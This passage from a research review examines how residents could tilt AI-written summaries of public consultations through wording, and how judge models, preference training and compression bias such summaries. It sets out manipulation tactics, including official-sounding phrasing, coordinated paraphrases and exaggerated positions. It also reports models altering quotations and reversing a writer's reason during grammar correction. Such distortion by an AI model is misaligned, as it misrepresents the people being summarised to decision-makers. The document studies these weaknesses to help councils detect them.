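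Even the best method left out more than half of the key points. Summaries often omit claims without any attack, so if one summary leaves out Carol's chemist, that is no evidence that Ben did anything. The council would have to measure coverage for each side separately over many runs and check whether the gap widens when Ben changes his wording. DeliberationJudge, the scoring model used for the earlier finding on minority opinions, could add a score for how well the summary represents each resident's view.

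Coverage counts every claim equally, whether or not it bears on the decision. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, instead map which arguments support or attack each provision under debate, or one another. Every provision starts with a strength of 0.5 and every argument from a speech with 0.2. Two supporting arguments of strengths *a* and *b* combine to *a* + *b* − *ab*, and attacking arguments combine the same way. The provision's strength then moves up or down from 0.5 by half the difference between combined support and combined attack.

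In the high street example, Ben's and Dev's arguments support the closure and Asha's and Carol's attack it. Each pair has a combined strength of 0.36, so the closure's score stays at 0.5. If a summary drops Carol's argument, the strength of the attack falls to 0.2 and the closure's score rises to 0.58. If it drops Asha's as well, the score rises to 0.68, even though every sentence left in the summary is accurate.

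Cunningham and colleagues applied this to European Parliament debates from 2006 to 2008, and reported scores for two of them, each summarised by Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku. BERTScore was between 0.82 and 0.84 for all four summaries, so it barely distinguished them. But only 19 to 53% of provisions stayed on the same side of 0.5 as in the debate, and at most 52% stayed within 0.1 of their original strength. In the second debate, the summaries left out much of the opposition, which made contested provisions seem strongly supported. A provision on continuing a programme of better regulation had a strength of 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. Sonnet's version fails the same-side test even though the strength changed by only 0.07, so here too the threshold exaggerates a small change.

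Some of these changes may come from the mapping rather than the summaries. Claude Haiku did the mapping, and in a separate test it classified only 68% of the relations between arguments correctly. Experts in EU politics agreed with each other on 77%, with kappa values from 0.30 to 0.54 depending on the topic. In Haiku's summary, the mapping counted a general remark about making the internal market attractive as support for the better-regulation programme, though the link is weak. Errors like this matter less in a test of framing, because the council would compare two short summaries with each other instead of a summary with a long transcript, and a mistake that affects both summaries equally cancels out.

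### Errors in the judge

Most of these measures rely on a language model's judgement at some point. Chat models often decline to take sides on controversial questions, but they can still favour one side when they judge other answers. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ten sets of questions on which people disagree, from moral dilemmas to matters of taste. One set contained 100 topics from the debate website ProCon. When GPT-4o answered these questions with neutrality as an explicit option, it was neutral 94% of the time. When it compared an answer for each side, it declared a tie in only 18% of cases, and when it scored the two answers separately from 0 to 10, it gave them equal scores in 23%. The corresponding figures for Claude 3.5 Haiku were 90%, 1% and 18%.

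The separate scores probably make the judges look more partisan than they are, since any difference between two scores counts as taking a side. Across most models and tasks, the winning and losing answers were only about 1.1 points apart. One answer may also have been better written. Radharapu and colleagues found that judges attended more to the quality of the reasoning and presentation than to the position. This is a different problem for the council, because a judge might rate a persuasive summary as leaning further than a dull one with the same content.

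A constant bias in the judge cancels out of the shift, just as a constant slant in the summariser does. But a judge that stretches or compresses the scale changes the size of the measured shift. Yun and colleagues had three models judge the same plain-language summaries, and the average effect of spin on the 0-to-10 benefit question was 2.47, 3.59 or 4.32 points, depending on the judge. The choice of judge affected the result more than the choice of summariser. An excess shift of 0.23 from one judge therefore can't be compared with 0.23 from another, and a council ranking summarisers would have to use the same judges for all of them.

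A constant leaning in the judge does matter when the council wants to know whether a summary is neutral. *PoliticsBench* (2026) gave three judge models a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced text to score, with positive numbers for the left. The scores averaged about 50, −62 and 16, so the balanced text was scored as somewhat left-leaning. The judges agreed closely throughout the study (kappa of 0.84 to 0.91), so agreement between judges does not prove that their zero is in the right place. The council can run the same check with a few summaries that residents on both sides accept as fair.

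The prompt can bias a judge too. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge that accepts or rejects answers to questions about videos. When most of the worked examples in its prompt were acceptances, its acceptance rate rose 20 to 30 points above the human consensus. An equal surplus of rejections had no such effect. Nobody seems to have repeated this with lean scores, but a council that puts sample summaries in its judge's prompt should balance them and test whether swapping them changes the scores.

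People have to check the judge model's scores. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average score of three judge models correlated with the average of three human raters at 0.63 over 100 responses, so the two shared about 40% of their variation. That level of agreement is usable for averages over many summaries but weak for any single one. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which looks for bias between countries in international conflicts, used human annotators, a second judge from a different model family, and a version of the test with the countries' names hidden. By contrast, *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) rated the political neutrality of summaries with a single judge model and left expert evaluation to future work.

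Human raters need precautions as well. In an earlier experiment, which *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) adapted for language models, people rated political statements that carried different party labels. They were more likely to rate a statement positively if it had the label of Austria's Greens, and negatively if it had the label of the far-right FPÖ. So neither human nor model raters of the high-street summaries should be told which residents or campaign groups contributed to them.

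## What summarisers select, reorder and leave out

Summarisers change the tone and balance of what people write even when everyone writes in good faith. Ben can exploit these changes only if his wording affects them, and few studies of summarisers have checked whether wording has this effect.

### Changes of tone

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had language models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 NPR and CNN interviews. The first version of their study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), tested GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-mini. The final version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, added Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B. GPT-4o-mini labelled every source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. Averaged over the six models, a summary's label differed from its source's in 26.42%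 of cases.

The first four models averaged 21.86%, but the two added later, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, did worse, changing the label of about 27% of reviews and more than 40% of interviews. A newer model is therefore not necessarily more faithful to the tone of its source. These models are small or old, though, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on the large models that a government would probably use today.

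Most of the changes were mild. Among the first four models, interviews mostly shifted between neutral and negative, in both directions, and reviews most often shifted from positive to neutral. Complete reversals from positive to negative never exceeded 2.2% of summaries, and neither did those from negative to positive.

Some of the changes may also be labelling errors. Alessa and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's labels matched customers' star ratings for 92% of 500 reviews. If its mistakes on a source and on the summary were independent, they could make the labels differ in up to 15% of pairs with no real change of tone, which is as high as the rate for Llama-3-8B on reviews (14.5%). The mistakes probably aren't independent, since reviews that are hard to label tend to produce summaries that are also hard to label. Even so, the lower rates are weak evidence of any real change. Labelling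 errors are much less likely to explain the rates above 40%.

A peer reviewer of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* objected that it had no human summaries for comparison, and the researchers agreed that it can't show whether models are better or worse than people. People also reframe what they summarise. In the FIFO benchmark, about half of the human-written summaries of political news counted as framed.

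The study also tested whether a change of tone affects readers. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or model-written summaries of those reviews. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The university describes this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 60%.

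The researchers found that large effect using summaries they had chosen because a model wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. Such cases made up only about 4% of the review summaries from the first four models. The experiment is good evidence that a wrong tone can change a decision, but it doesn't show that an ordinary summary makes people more likely to buy.

Ben can't learn from this study which wordings cause a favourable change, because each review existed in only one version. Such wordings seem likely to be found in texts that mix praise and criticism, since a summary can keep more of one than the other. In one example, a customer praised a tablet's apps and speed but returned it for lack of storage. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral but labelled GPT-3.5-turbo's summary of it negative. If Ben admits that some shops may suffer, he could do so in a subordinate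 clause and give his children's safety its own sentence. His claims would stay the same, and the summariser might give the admission less space, though Alessa and colleagues did not test this.

### What comes first

The same study measured whether summaries favour the beginning of a text. The researchers split each source into three equal parts and calculated how similar in meaning the summary was to each. They counted a summary as biased towards the beginning if its similarity to the first third exceeded its similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05. On average, 10.12% of summaries met this condition. The rate was 5.94% for the first four models and between 13.0% and 23.7% for the two newer ones.

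The effect is statistically clear but small for a typical summary. Gemma-3-27B had the highest rate, on reviews, yet its average similarity was 0.924 for the first third and 0.896 for the middle. The 0.05 cutoff was a rule of thumb, and a different cutoff would give a different percentage. People also tend to put their main point first, so even a perfect summary could resemble the opening more than the middle. To separate the effect of position from that of importance, researchers would have to move the same sentence within a text and check whether it gets more space in the summary when it comes first.

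If position does matter, Ben should open with his children's walk to school, which takes no extra effort and looks entirely normal. But the reviews in the study averaged about 2,200 tokens (the word fragments that models read), or well over a thousand words, while an opinion written for the Habermas Machine averages 65 words. A summariser may not favour the first sentence when there are only three.

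Ben might also hope to benefit from having his paragraph read first. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the study on minority opinions, tested the effect of order with GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B on lists of 500 and 1,000 comments. Comments near the top of the list were represented no better than those near the bottom. The paper's introduction mentions "order bias" among its findings, but its data show no consistent pattern. This is reassuring for large consultations, but it doesn't settle whether order matters with only five opinions.

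Alessa and colleagues compared 18 ways of reducing these biases and other errors and found that fixing one problem often made another worse. The table shows four of their results for Llama-3-8B on Amazon reviews.

| Method | Summaries with a changed tone | Summaries favouring the beginning |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| Make negative words less likely | 13.6% | 18.4% |
| Summarise each third separately, then combine | 15.1% | 15.1% |
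| Tell the model to be unbiased and omit nothing | 15.2% | 22.9% |

At best, the method produced nine fewer changes in tone per thousand reviews, which could be chance. Meanwhile, the share of summaries favouring the beginning of the text more than doubled. A council that adopted this method to keep its summaries even-handed might give Ben's opening sentence more influence over them.

### Unusual reasons

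*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* also introduced DeliberationBank, a dataset for testing whether summaries represent the people whose opinions they summarise. It contains 3,000 opinions from US participants, 300 on each of ten questions about topics such as tipping, health care and refugees. Five models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and judged a summary on the same question. They rated from 1 to 5 how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it. They also compared it with a second summary.

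The researchers used 3,600 of these judgements to train DeliberationJudge and kept 900 to test it. The judge is a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a small language model that doesn't generate text. Given the question, one person's opinion and a summary, it predicts the four ratings that person would give. Its predictions correlated moderately with human ratings (0.48), well above the best general-purpose model (about 0.20).

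DeliberationJudge then scored summaries from 18 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Overall scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62. The researchers classed opinions as minority opinions if they were unusually far in meaning from their nearest neighbours. Across the ten questions, these opinions scored about 0.036 lower for representation than the others. The gap was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model, and about 34 times as large as the gap for randomly chosen opinions.

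One point on the original five-point rating corresponds to 0.125, so a gap of 0.036 is a little under a third of a point. The disadvantage is small, but it affects the same kind of person every time, and choosing a better model barely reduces it.

On yes-or-no questions, the researchers looked for minority opinions separately among supporters, opponents and undecided people. A minority opinion here therefore means an unusual reason, such as linking tariffs to conversations about race, rather than the position of the losing side. In the high street example, Carol's need to be dropped at the chemist might count as a minority opinion among opponents even if most people were opponents.

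The random comparison rules out group size as the explanation for the gap, but not a weakness in the judge. DeliberationJudge may fail to recognise an unusual reason in a summary because its training data contained few similar ones. Ratings from the people who hold these unusual views would show whether this explains the gap.

If the gap is real, Carol has a reason to describe her problem in more common terms. "People need access to the shops" is closer to Dev's concern about buses than "someone has to be able to drop me at the chemist", and the summariser might give a shared concern about access more weight than two separate problems. But she could lose the detail that makes her case distinctive, and the council might protect bus access while forgetting about cars that drop off disabled visitors. Ben could use the same approach deceptively, by presenting an unusual reason as a common concern.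 The study did not test either kind of rewriting.

### Repetition across texts

The best evidence that similar texts gain influence together comes from online shopping. Amazon's review summaries begin with software that finds the keywords reviewers mention most. A model then judges whether the reviews containing each keyword are positive or negative about it, and a small language model turns the results into a paragraph. Reviews that mention none of the chosen keywords don't affect the summary's tone.

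Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, argue that this design favours paid reviewers. People inventing praise tend to mention general merits, so fake reviews resemble each other, whereas genuine customers describe varied personal experiences. They found that fake reviews were longer and more alike than genuine positive ones, and more positive even at the same star rating. Products likely to have fake reviews also had summaries that were more positive than their average ratings would predict.

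After Amazon introduced the summaries, sales ranks worsened by around 10% for products it sold itself and improved by around 20% for those likely to have fake reviews. The researchers could not see which reviews were fake, so they relied on indirect signs. For instance, they treated products sold by Amazon itself as unlikely to have fake reviews, because earlier work found that Amazon hardly ever buys them. Other differences between these groups could explain part of the result. But the pattern disappeared among expensive products, for which fake reviews cost sellers more, which supports the fake-review explanation.

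This is close to a real case of people tilting a summary through what they write, though the sellers were probably trying to raise their star ratings and may have gained the better summaries by accident. The case also involves false claims and many accounts, while Ben has one account and honest views. He could still ask ten neighbours who agree with him to write about "giving the street back". Campaign groups have long given supporters template letters, but officials can recognise these because they are nearly identical. Ten chatbot paraphrases that keep the same key phrase would be harder to spot.

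A model that reads the residents' paragraphs directly doesn't count keywords as Amazon's software does, so it may give repetition less weight. But a summariser that has to find what people share will still look for common themes in some way. Zhai and Ching warn that making the current kind of algorithm more accurate would only increase the bias.

### Political lean

Ben might also benefit from a summariser that already favours his side. In *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024) looked for such a bias in summaries of 20,344 news articles on abortion, guns, health care, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. They had LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and PaLM 2 write three summaries of each article: one with a pro-Democratic slant, one with a pro-Republican slant and one with no political instruction.

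For each party, they then trained a classifier to tell the slanted summaries from the default ones. If the classifier does badly, the two kinds of summary must be similar. Their index of political lean is

P = accuracy (Democratic v. default) − accuracy (Republican v. default)

so a negative value means that the default summaries look more like the Democratic ones. The average was −2.83 percentage points. PaLM 2 on guns had the most extreme value, −9.49, while Vicuna's average was almost exactly zero (−0.04).

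An index of −9.49 doesn't mean that 9% of the summaries were biased. The classifiers were only slightly better than chance (50%) at telling the summaries apart, with average accuracies of about 55% for the Democratic comparison and 58% for the Republican one. The index also doesn't correct for the political slant of the articles. If more of them came from left-leaning outlets, a faithful summary would resemble the Democratic version more often. And if the models exaggerated more when asked to sound Republican, those summaries would be easier to distinguish from the default ones, even if the default ones were neutral.

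The four models date from 2023, and Vijay and colleagues left larger ones such as GPT-4 to future work. A later experiment found a left-leaning bias in a different task, in which seven models wrote 10,850 news articles from supplied opinions on 31 political topics. Neutral articles were rare even when the opinions were evenly balanced. The models also altered 33 to 38% of the quotations so that a supporter's statement expressed the opposite view, despite instructions not to distort them.

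Those were generated news articles, which leave more room for invention than consensus statements do. Altered quotations would still be a serious problem in a consultation report, where quotations are supposed to let readers check the summary against what people wrote. A council can catch these errors by searching for each quotation in the original submissions.

Whether a model's political lean helps or hurts Ben depends on whether it favours car-free streets. To avoid relying on luck, he would need wording that strengthens the lean. For example, he might borrow phrases that the model associates with the side it favours, so that it repeats them more readily. Vijay and colleagues didn't reword any articles, so their results can't show whether this works.

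### Live discussions

Models can also influence a group before anyone writes a summary. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments for Google DeepMind. Groups of three discussed by text how to divide a donation budget between charities, with $7,200 of real money at stake. The first experiment, with 204 people, compared three models as facilitators. The second, with 675, compared different facilitation styles against having no facilitator.

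The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement in either experiment, but they changed the share given to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. A researcher who measured only agreement would have missed this. The typical change was presumably smaller, since 5.5 points was the largest for any charity.

Participants preferred discussions with a facilitator, most often because those discussions felt more inclusive, although neither a survey nor the transcripts showed that people took part more equally. Participants also reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the facilitators had influenced the outcome. If that carries over to written consultations, asking residents whether they trust a summary would be a poor way to check whether it is tilted.

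Parisi and colleagues studied the facilitator's influence, not that of a participant trying to use the facilitator. A live discussion would give Ben more opportunities than a single paragraph, since he could see how the facilitator responded to one phrase and try another. But the other people present could object.

### Slant and sensitivity

Ben may benefit from a summariser's constant slant, but he can't increase it. What he can exploit is sensitivity to wording, as these invented lean scores for two summarisers show:

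| Summariser | Ben writes "closing the street to cars" | Ben writes "giving the street back to people" | Framing shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the fair score is 0, A is biased, but Ben can barely manipulate it. B is neutral until someone chooses the right phrase, so a council that tested both on plainly worded opinions would pick B, even though it is easier to manipulate.

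The studies of political lean and unusual reasons mostly help the council detect a summariser like A. To detect one like B, researchers have to change the wording and keep the facts the same. Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues (2025) did this for fact-checking in *PolBiX*, writing pairs of German claims that state the same fact, one with a gentler word and the other with a harsher one. The same approach would work with residents' opinions.

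Product recommendations provide some direct evidence that models are sensitive to how their sources are written. In *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly*, Alhamoud tested 19 persuasion techniques from advertising and communication research in the kind of comparison articles that AI shopping agents read. The techniques affected the rankings of all seven models tested, including the fairly recent GPT-5.4. But a ranking has to put one product first, and a small influence can be enough to change the order. A consensus statement can mention both sides, which may reduce the effect of a loaded phrase or may make the phrase seem more respectable.

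## The pull towards moderate wording and how it can be exploited

Geist complained that the official summary of Canada's AI consultation turned blunt expert advice into balanced language. A summariser has a *moderation tendency* if it habitually replaces strong or one-sided wording with measured wording. If this tendency is real and predictable, Ben can exploit it by writing in the style of a council report. His sentences might get through unchanged, while Asha's "this will kill my bakery" might reach the councillors as "concerns about trade".

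### What preference training does to tone

*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries from the same models before and after preference training. It tested two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on Reddit posts and news articles chosen for their clearly positive or negative sentiment. The models first learned to summarise by imitating reference summaries. Some versions then learned from a reward model through PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Others went through DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse summaries without a separate reward model.

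A classifier scored the sentiment of every summary, and the researchers calculated the variance of the scores. A low variance means that the summaries all have a similar tone, however angry or delighted the originals were. The researchers put the overall fall in variance at 30 to 40% for PPO and 25 to 30% for DPO, but their detailed results vary much more with β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model:

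| Training | β | Sentiment variance | Fall from imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | – | 0.210 | – |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | 12% |
| PPO | 0.10 | 0.121 | 42% |
| PPO | 0.20 | 0.073 | 65% |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | 20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | 28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | 33% |

Three people also rated 50 pairs of summaries and found the PPO versions more neutral, with an average of 2.1 against 3.4 for the imitation-only versions. Overlap with the reference summaries rose slightly after preference training, so a developer who checked only that standard measure would have seen an improvement.

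Krasitskii and colleagues offer two explanations for the pull towards moderate wording. One is that a reward model combines the judgements of people who disagree, and neutral wording may be the safest way to please all of them. Suppose half the raters give "dangerous traffic" a score of 2 and the other half give it −3, while everyone gives "traffic" a 0. "Dangerous traffic" averages −0.5, so training favours "traffic". But if the second half had given it −1, it would average 0.5 and training would favour "dangerous traffic". Because training maximises the average reward, disagreement leads to neutral wording only if raters' dislike of strong wording outweighs their liking for it. The study did not measure whether it does.

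The other explanation is that the penalty suppresses emotional words. The researchers estimated how each part of the training objective changed the probability of these words, and found that 82% of the penalty's effect on them was negative. The 82% is not the penalty's share of the total suppression. *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization*, a companion paper by the same team (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026), puts that share at 62% and the reward's at 28%.

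This explanation has a problem. The penalty discourages a model from moving away from the imitation-only version, which had the most varied sentiment of all. In theory, the model that best satisfies the training objective gives a summary *y* a probability proportional to

p(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where p(y) is its probability under the original model and r(y) is its reward. As β grows, the exponential gets closer to 1 for every summary, and the trained model gets closer to the original. A heavier penalty should therefore have brought the variance back towards 0.210, but it fell to 0.073. The researchers argue that the penalty suppresses rare words, yet it should protect any emotional word that the original model would have used. In their experiments, relaxing the penalty on emotional words did raise the variance from 0.121 to as much as 0.167, so the penalty seems to matter in practice. Neither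 paper explains why it works in this direction.

The fall in variance is better established than its cause, but the evidence for both comes from small models that summarised one text at a time. The evidence from other languages is weaker. The first paper gives the variance in eight languages after training but not before. The companion paper compares summaries with their source texts and finds that variance fell by amounts ranging from 25% in English to about 38% in Hungarian. Shortening the texts could explain some of that, and the machine translation used to produce the versions in other languages may have changed how strongly they were worded. The two papers also share several results, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

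### Neutral output from a partisan model

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turned it into a chat assistant. Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a direction in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes to choose a word) that separates Republican tweets from Democratic ones. Both versions of the model then completed 84 sentence openings, and Tam measured where each opening fell along that direction.

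The scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 in the base model but only from −0.01 to 0.39 in the chat version, a range less than a quarter as wide. Given "Abortion access in America should be", the base model continued with "a right, not a privilege", while the chat version called it "a complex and sensitive topic" and listed arguments on each side. Given "Medicare for All would", the base model predicted disaster and the chat version described the proposal.

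Tam then pushed the activations in directions associated with particular partisan messages, such as progressive advocacy. The base model's text shifted to match, while the chat version's stayed balanced. But in Tam's earlier work, pushing along the whole partisan direction made the chat version reverse its stance on some prompts. The training seems to have disconnected the partisan patterns from the output without removing them. Tam suggests that signs of a user's politics could reactivate them. If residents' paragraphs could do the same, partisan vocabulary might help Ben after all, but Tam did not test this with conversations or summaries.

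The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because Meta trained the chat version by imitation, by selecting the best of several answers and by DPO, and the differences reflect all three. The chat version also learned to answer a prompt, whereas the base model only continues it, and a sentence that opens like a slogan often continues like one. Tam also used the chat version to find the partisan direction, so the scores are less informative about the base model. The study does show that a chat model by default responds to political topics with a balanced list of views, which is close to what a council would expect in a summary.

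### Mixed evidence from rewriting and citation

Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, asked language models to improve essays and short arguments. With Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, the model they examined most closely, the average sentiment of the texts fell from 0.13 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1, which they describe as a move towards neutral. The change is tiny, and since the originals were slightly positive on average, a model that made everything a bit more negative would produce the same result. To tell moderation from a negative shift, they would need to check whether negative texts became more positive. Short German arguments became more positive, but those texts were mostly neutral to begin with.

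A larger effect appears in scientific writing. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed citation sentences from 1,746 conference papers on language technology and had six models write replacements from the surrounding text. Human authors criticised or contrasted the cited work in 19% of cases, compared with 10.7 to 17.2% for the models. The models replaced 12.5 to 31.1% of critical sentences with supportive ones, but only 3.6 to 7.6% of supportive sentences with critical ones.

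Much of that is a tendency towards supportive rather than moderate wording, because five of the six models also wrote more supportive citations than people did. The models weren't given the missing sentences, so Liu and colleagues measured what models write by default, not how they reword an existing criticism. The summariser would have Asha's objection in its input, which should make the objection harder to turn into support.

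Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found changes in both directions. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini. Among those who had it write much of their essay, the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than among people without access. But participants chose how much to use the model, so those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more.

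The same researchers also had three newer models revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed. Positive words became 37 to 54% more frequent and negative words 24 to 38% more frequent, while the students' own revisions typically changed these frequencies by less than 5%. The researchers counted words from a fixed list, which ignores context, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general flattening of emotion.

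One student argued that the advantages of self-driving cars did not make up for their "persistent cons", and that America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, reversed the student's reason by writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also removed "perhaps", which made the conclusion more definite.

A text's tone can therefore change separately from its position, so a model can write an essay that takes no side but is full of emotional words. Abdulhai and colleagues also found that the models used 40 to 60% fewer pronouns and moved away from first-person writing. "Moderate" may partly mean impersonal. If so, Carol's "I need someone to drop me at the chemist" is at risk of being reworded even though it isn't heated.

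### Common ground and compression

A consensus statement could be mild for reasons unrelated to preference training, such as the instruction to find common ground. Asha and Ben can't both endorse a statement that calls the closure a disaster or a triumph, so a summariser that follows the instruction well will use milder words than either of them.

Compression is another possible cause. Asha's paragraph might explain that a third of her customers come by car, that most buy bread on the way home, and that two slow months would put her out of business. In a 126-word statement for five people, this may shrink to "trade", losing the details that made her objection strong.

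In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents different parts of the facts about a disputed question and assigned each agent an initial yes or no. The agents read one another's posts and rewrote their own over three rounds. The researchers never asked the agents to agree, and told each one to keep its facts and change its view only if sufficiently persuaded. The agents' positions converged anyway, which is some evidence that a model can drift towards agreement without being told to find common ground.

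Over three rounds of discussing news topics, GPT-4.1 agents also lost 67.8% of the facts that mattered to the question. They lost 19.2% when they rewrote their posts three times without seeing anyone else's, so most of the loss came from having to fit several people's views into one paragraph, which a summariser also does. The facts that survived were more abstract than those that disappeared, averaging 2.73 against 2.33 on a five-point scale.

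When Wan and colleagues told the agents to be stubborn, the agents' positions stayed more varied, but the agents still lost nearly as many facts. Instructions seem to affect whether positions converge, while the loss of detail looks more like a result of compression. The experiment can't fully separate convergence from compression, because agents in a discussion have both more text to condense and other people's views to react to. It also measured positions and facts, not the strength of the wording.

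To separate the causes, researchers could give the same groups of opinions to a summariser and change one condition at a time:

| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Same model before and after preference training | Wording is stronger before |
| Instruction | "Find common ground" or "report the range of views" | Wording is stronger in the report on the range |
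| Compression | A short limit or as many words as the inputs contain | Wording is stronger in the long version |

They would then compare how strongly each claim is worded in the summary and in the original paragraph. Running all eight combinations would also show whether any of the causes work together, for instance whether the instruction softens wording only in models that have had preference training. The earlier version of the model must be able to follow instructions, so an imitation-trained version would be better than a raw base model.

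Krasitskii and colleagues made the first of these comparisons. Compression is unlikely to explain their result, because both versions of each model had to summarise. But they did not report the length of the summaries, and neither version had to find common ground. The cause matters to a council because a council can easily change an instruction or a word limit but can't retrain a commercial model.

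### Measured wording

Ben could exploit the pull towards moderate wording by writing calmly, so that the AI softens his opponents' wording instead of his. His plain version might be, "I want the high street closed to cars, because the traffic frightens me when my children walk to school." A more official version is, "The return of the high street to pedestrian use would address a safety concern on the route to school." Both versions give the same position and reason, but "return" carries the same presupposition as "giving back", and his own fear now sounds like an established safety concern.

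Asha writes: "This will kill my bakery. A third of my customers come by car, and nobody at the council cares." The summary might then favour Ben in wording that sounds moderate, such as "Returning the street to pedestrian use would address safety concerns, although some traders are worried."

This requires the summariser to change heated wording more than calm wording. The fall in sentiment variance supports the idea that it does, and Krasitskii and colleagues give examples in which preference training replaced charged expressions with neutral ones. The evidence from other models is less consistent. The edits studied by Abdulhai and colleagues added emotional words, and many of the larger models in the FIFO benchmark framed news more often than human writers did. Such a summariser might repeat "kill my bakery" because it is vivid.

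For Asha to lose out, the rewriting also has to weaken her argument, not just her tone. If the summary says that a baker who gets a third of her customers by car expects to close, she has lost nothing and may have gained credibility. If it says only that "some traders are worried", it leaves out the number and the seriousness of the threat. The agents' preference for abstract facts makes this kind of loss plausible, as does the grammar correction that reversed a student's reason. But those experiments didn't compare heated and calm versions of the same argument, so they can't show that heated wording increases the loss.

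Finally, Ben's calm sentence has to keep its slant in the summary. Of the conditions, this one has the best support from earlier evidence. The medical abstracts that Yun and colleagues studied were written in measured scientific prose, and their spin still carried over into the summaries. When Liu asked models to remove the slant from news articles, they left most of it in place. A summariser of opposing opinions might do better, because Asha's text would show that Ben's claim is disputed. It could also attribute the phrase to "one resident", which would remove most of the phrase's benefit to Ben.

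Gudiño-Rosero found that procedural attacks were more effective than emotional ones when the texts contained injected commands. This is consistent with the idea that moderate wording can be exploited, but it doesn't test that idea with ordinary arguments.

Ben's advantage also depends on how Asha writes. If she is as measured as he is, the summariser has no heated wording to tone down. But the people most likely to write heatedly are often those with the most to lose, and by "kill my bakery" Asha may mean that it will close. If so, a moderate paraphrase understates her claim, even if Ben did nothing to cause it.

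### Overstated positions

A different approach treats the summariser as something that looks for the middle. If it places the statement between the residents' positions, a resident can move that middle by claiming a more extreme position. Put the five residents on a scale from 0 (no restrictions on cars) to 10 (a complete closure), with Asha at 2, Carol at 4, Ewan at 5, Dev at 7 and Ben at 8. Now suppose Carol claims to be at 0:

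| | Asha | Carol | Ewan | Dev | Ben | Mean | Median | Midpoint of the extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest positions | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 5.2 | 5 | 5 |
| Carol claims 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 4.4 | 5 | 4 |

If the summariser behaves like a mean, Carol moves the result from 5.2 to 4.4, much closer to her real position of 4. If it behaves like a median, the result stays at 5, because Ewan is still in the middle. Carol could move the median only by claiming a position above 5, which would push it further from her, so she has no reason to exaggerate.

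The midpoint of the extremes moves the most, from 5 to 4. A summariser might work this way if it describes the strongest opinion on each side and then looks for a compromise between them. If one of *n* people moves their claimed position by *d*, the mean changes by *d*/*n*, so among 1,000 people Carol's exaggeration changes it by 0.004. But her exaggeration could change the midpoint of the extremes as much as it does among five.

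Exaggeration can also cancel out. If everyone knew the statement would follow the mean, Asha and Carol would claim 0, Dev and Ben would claim 10, and Ewan could stay at 5. The mean would be 5, close to the honest result. But if only Dev and Ben exaggerated, the mean would rise to 6.2, further from the views of the residents who answered honestly.

If Carol simply claims 0, she misreports her position, and the definition of framing manipulation excludes misreports. She is framing if she keeps her condition about the chemist but describes her objection so strongly that the summariser treats her as an outright opponent. The summariser has to infer her position from her prose, which doesn't include the number 4.

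This would work only if several things were true. First, the statement would have to depend on where the residents stand. Experiments by Wan and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it does. In 59 to 76% of cases, the position that most agents ended up with matched the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly. The expected figure would be 50% if the two were unrelated and yes and no were equally common. A group's apparent middle may therefore depend partly on the model's existing leaning, which Carol's exaggeration can't change.

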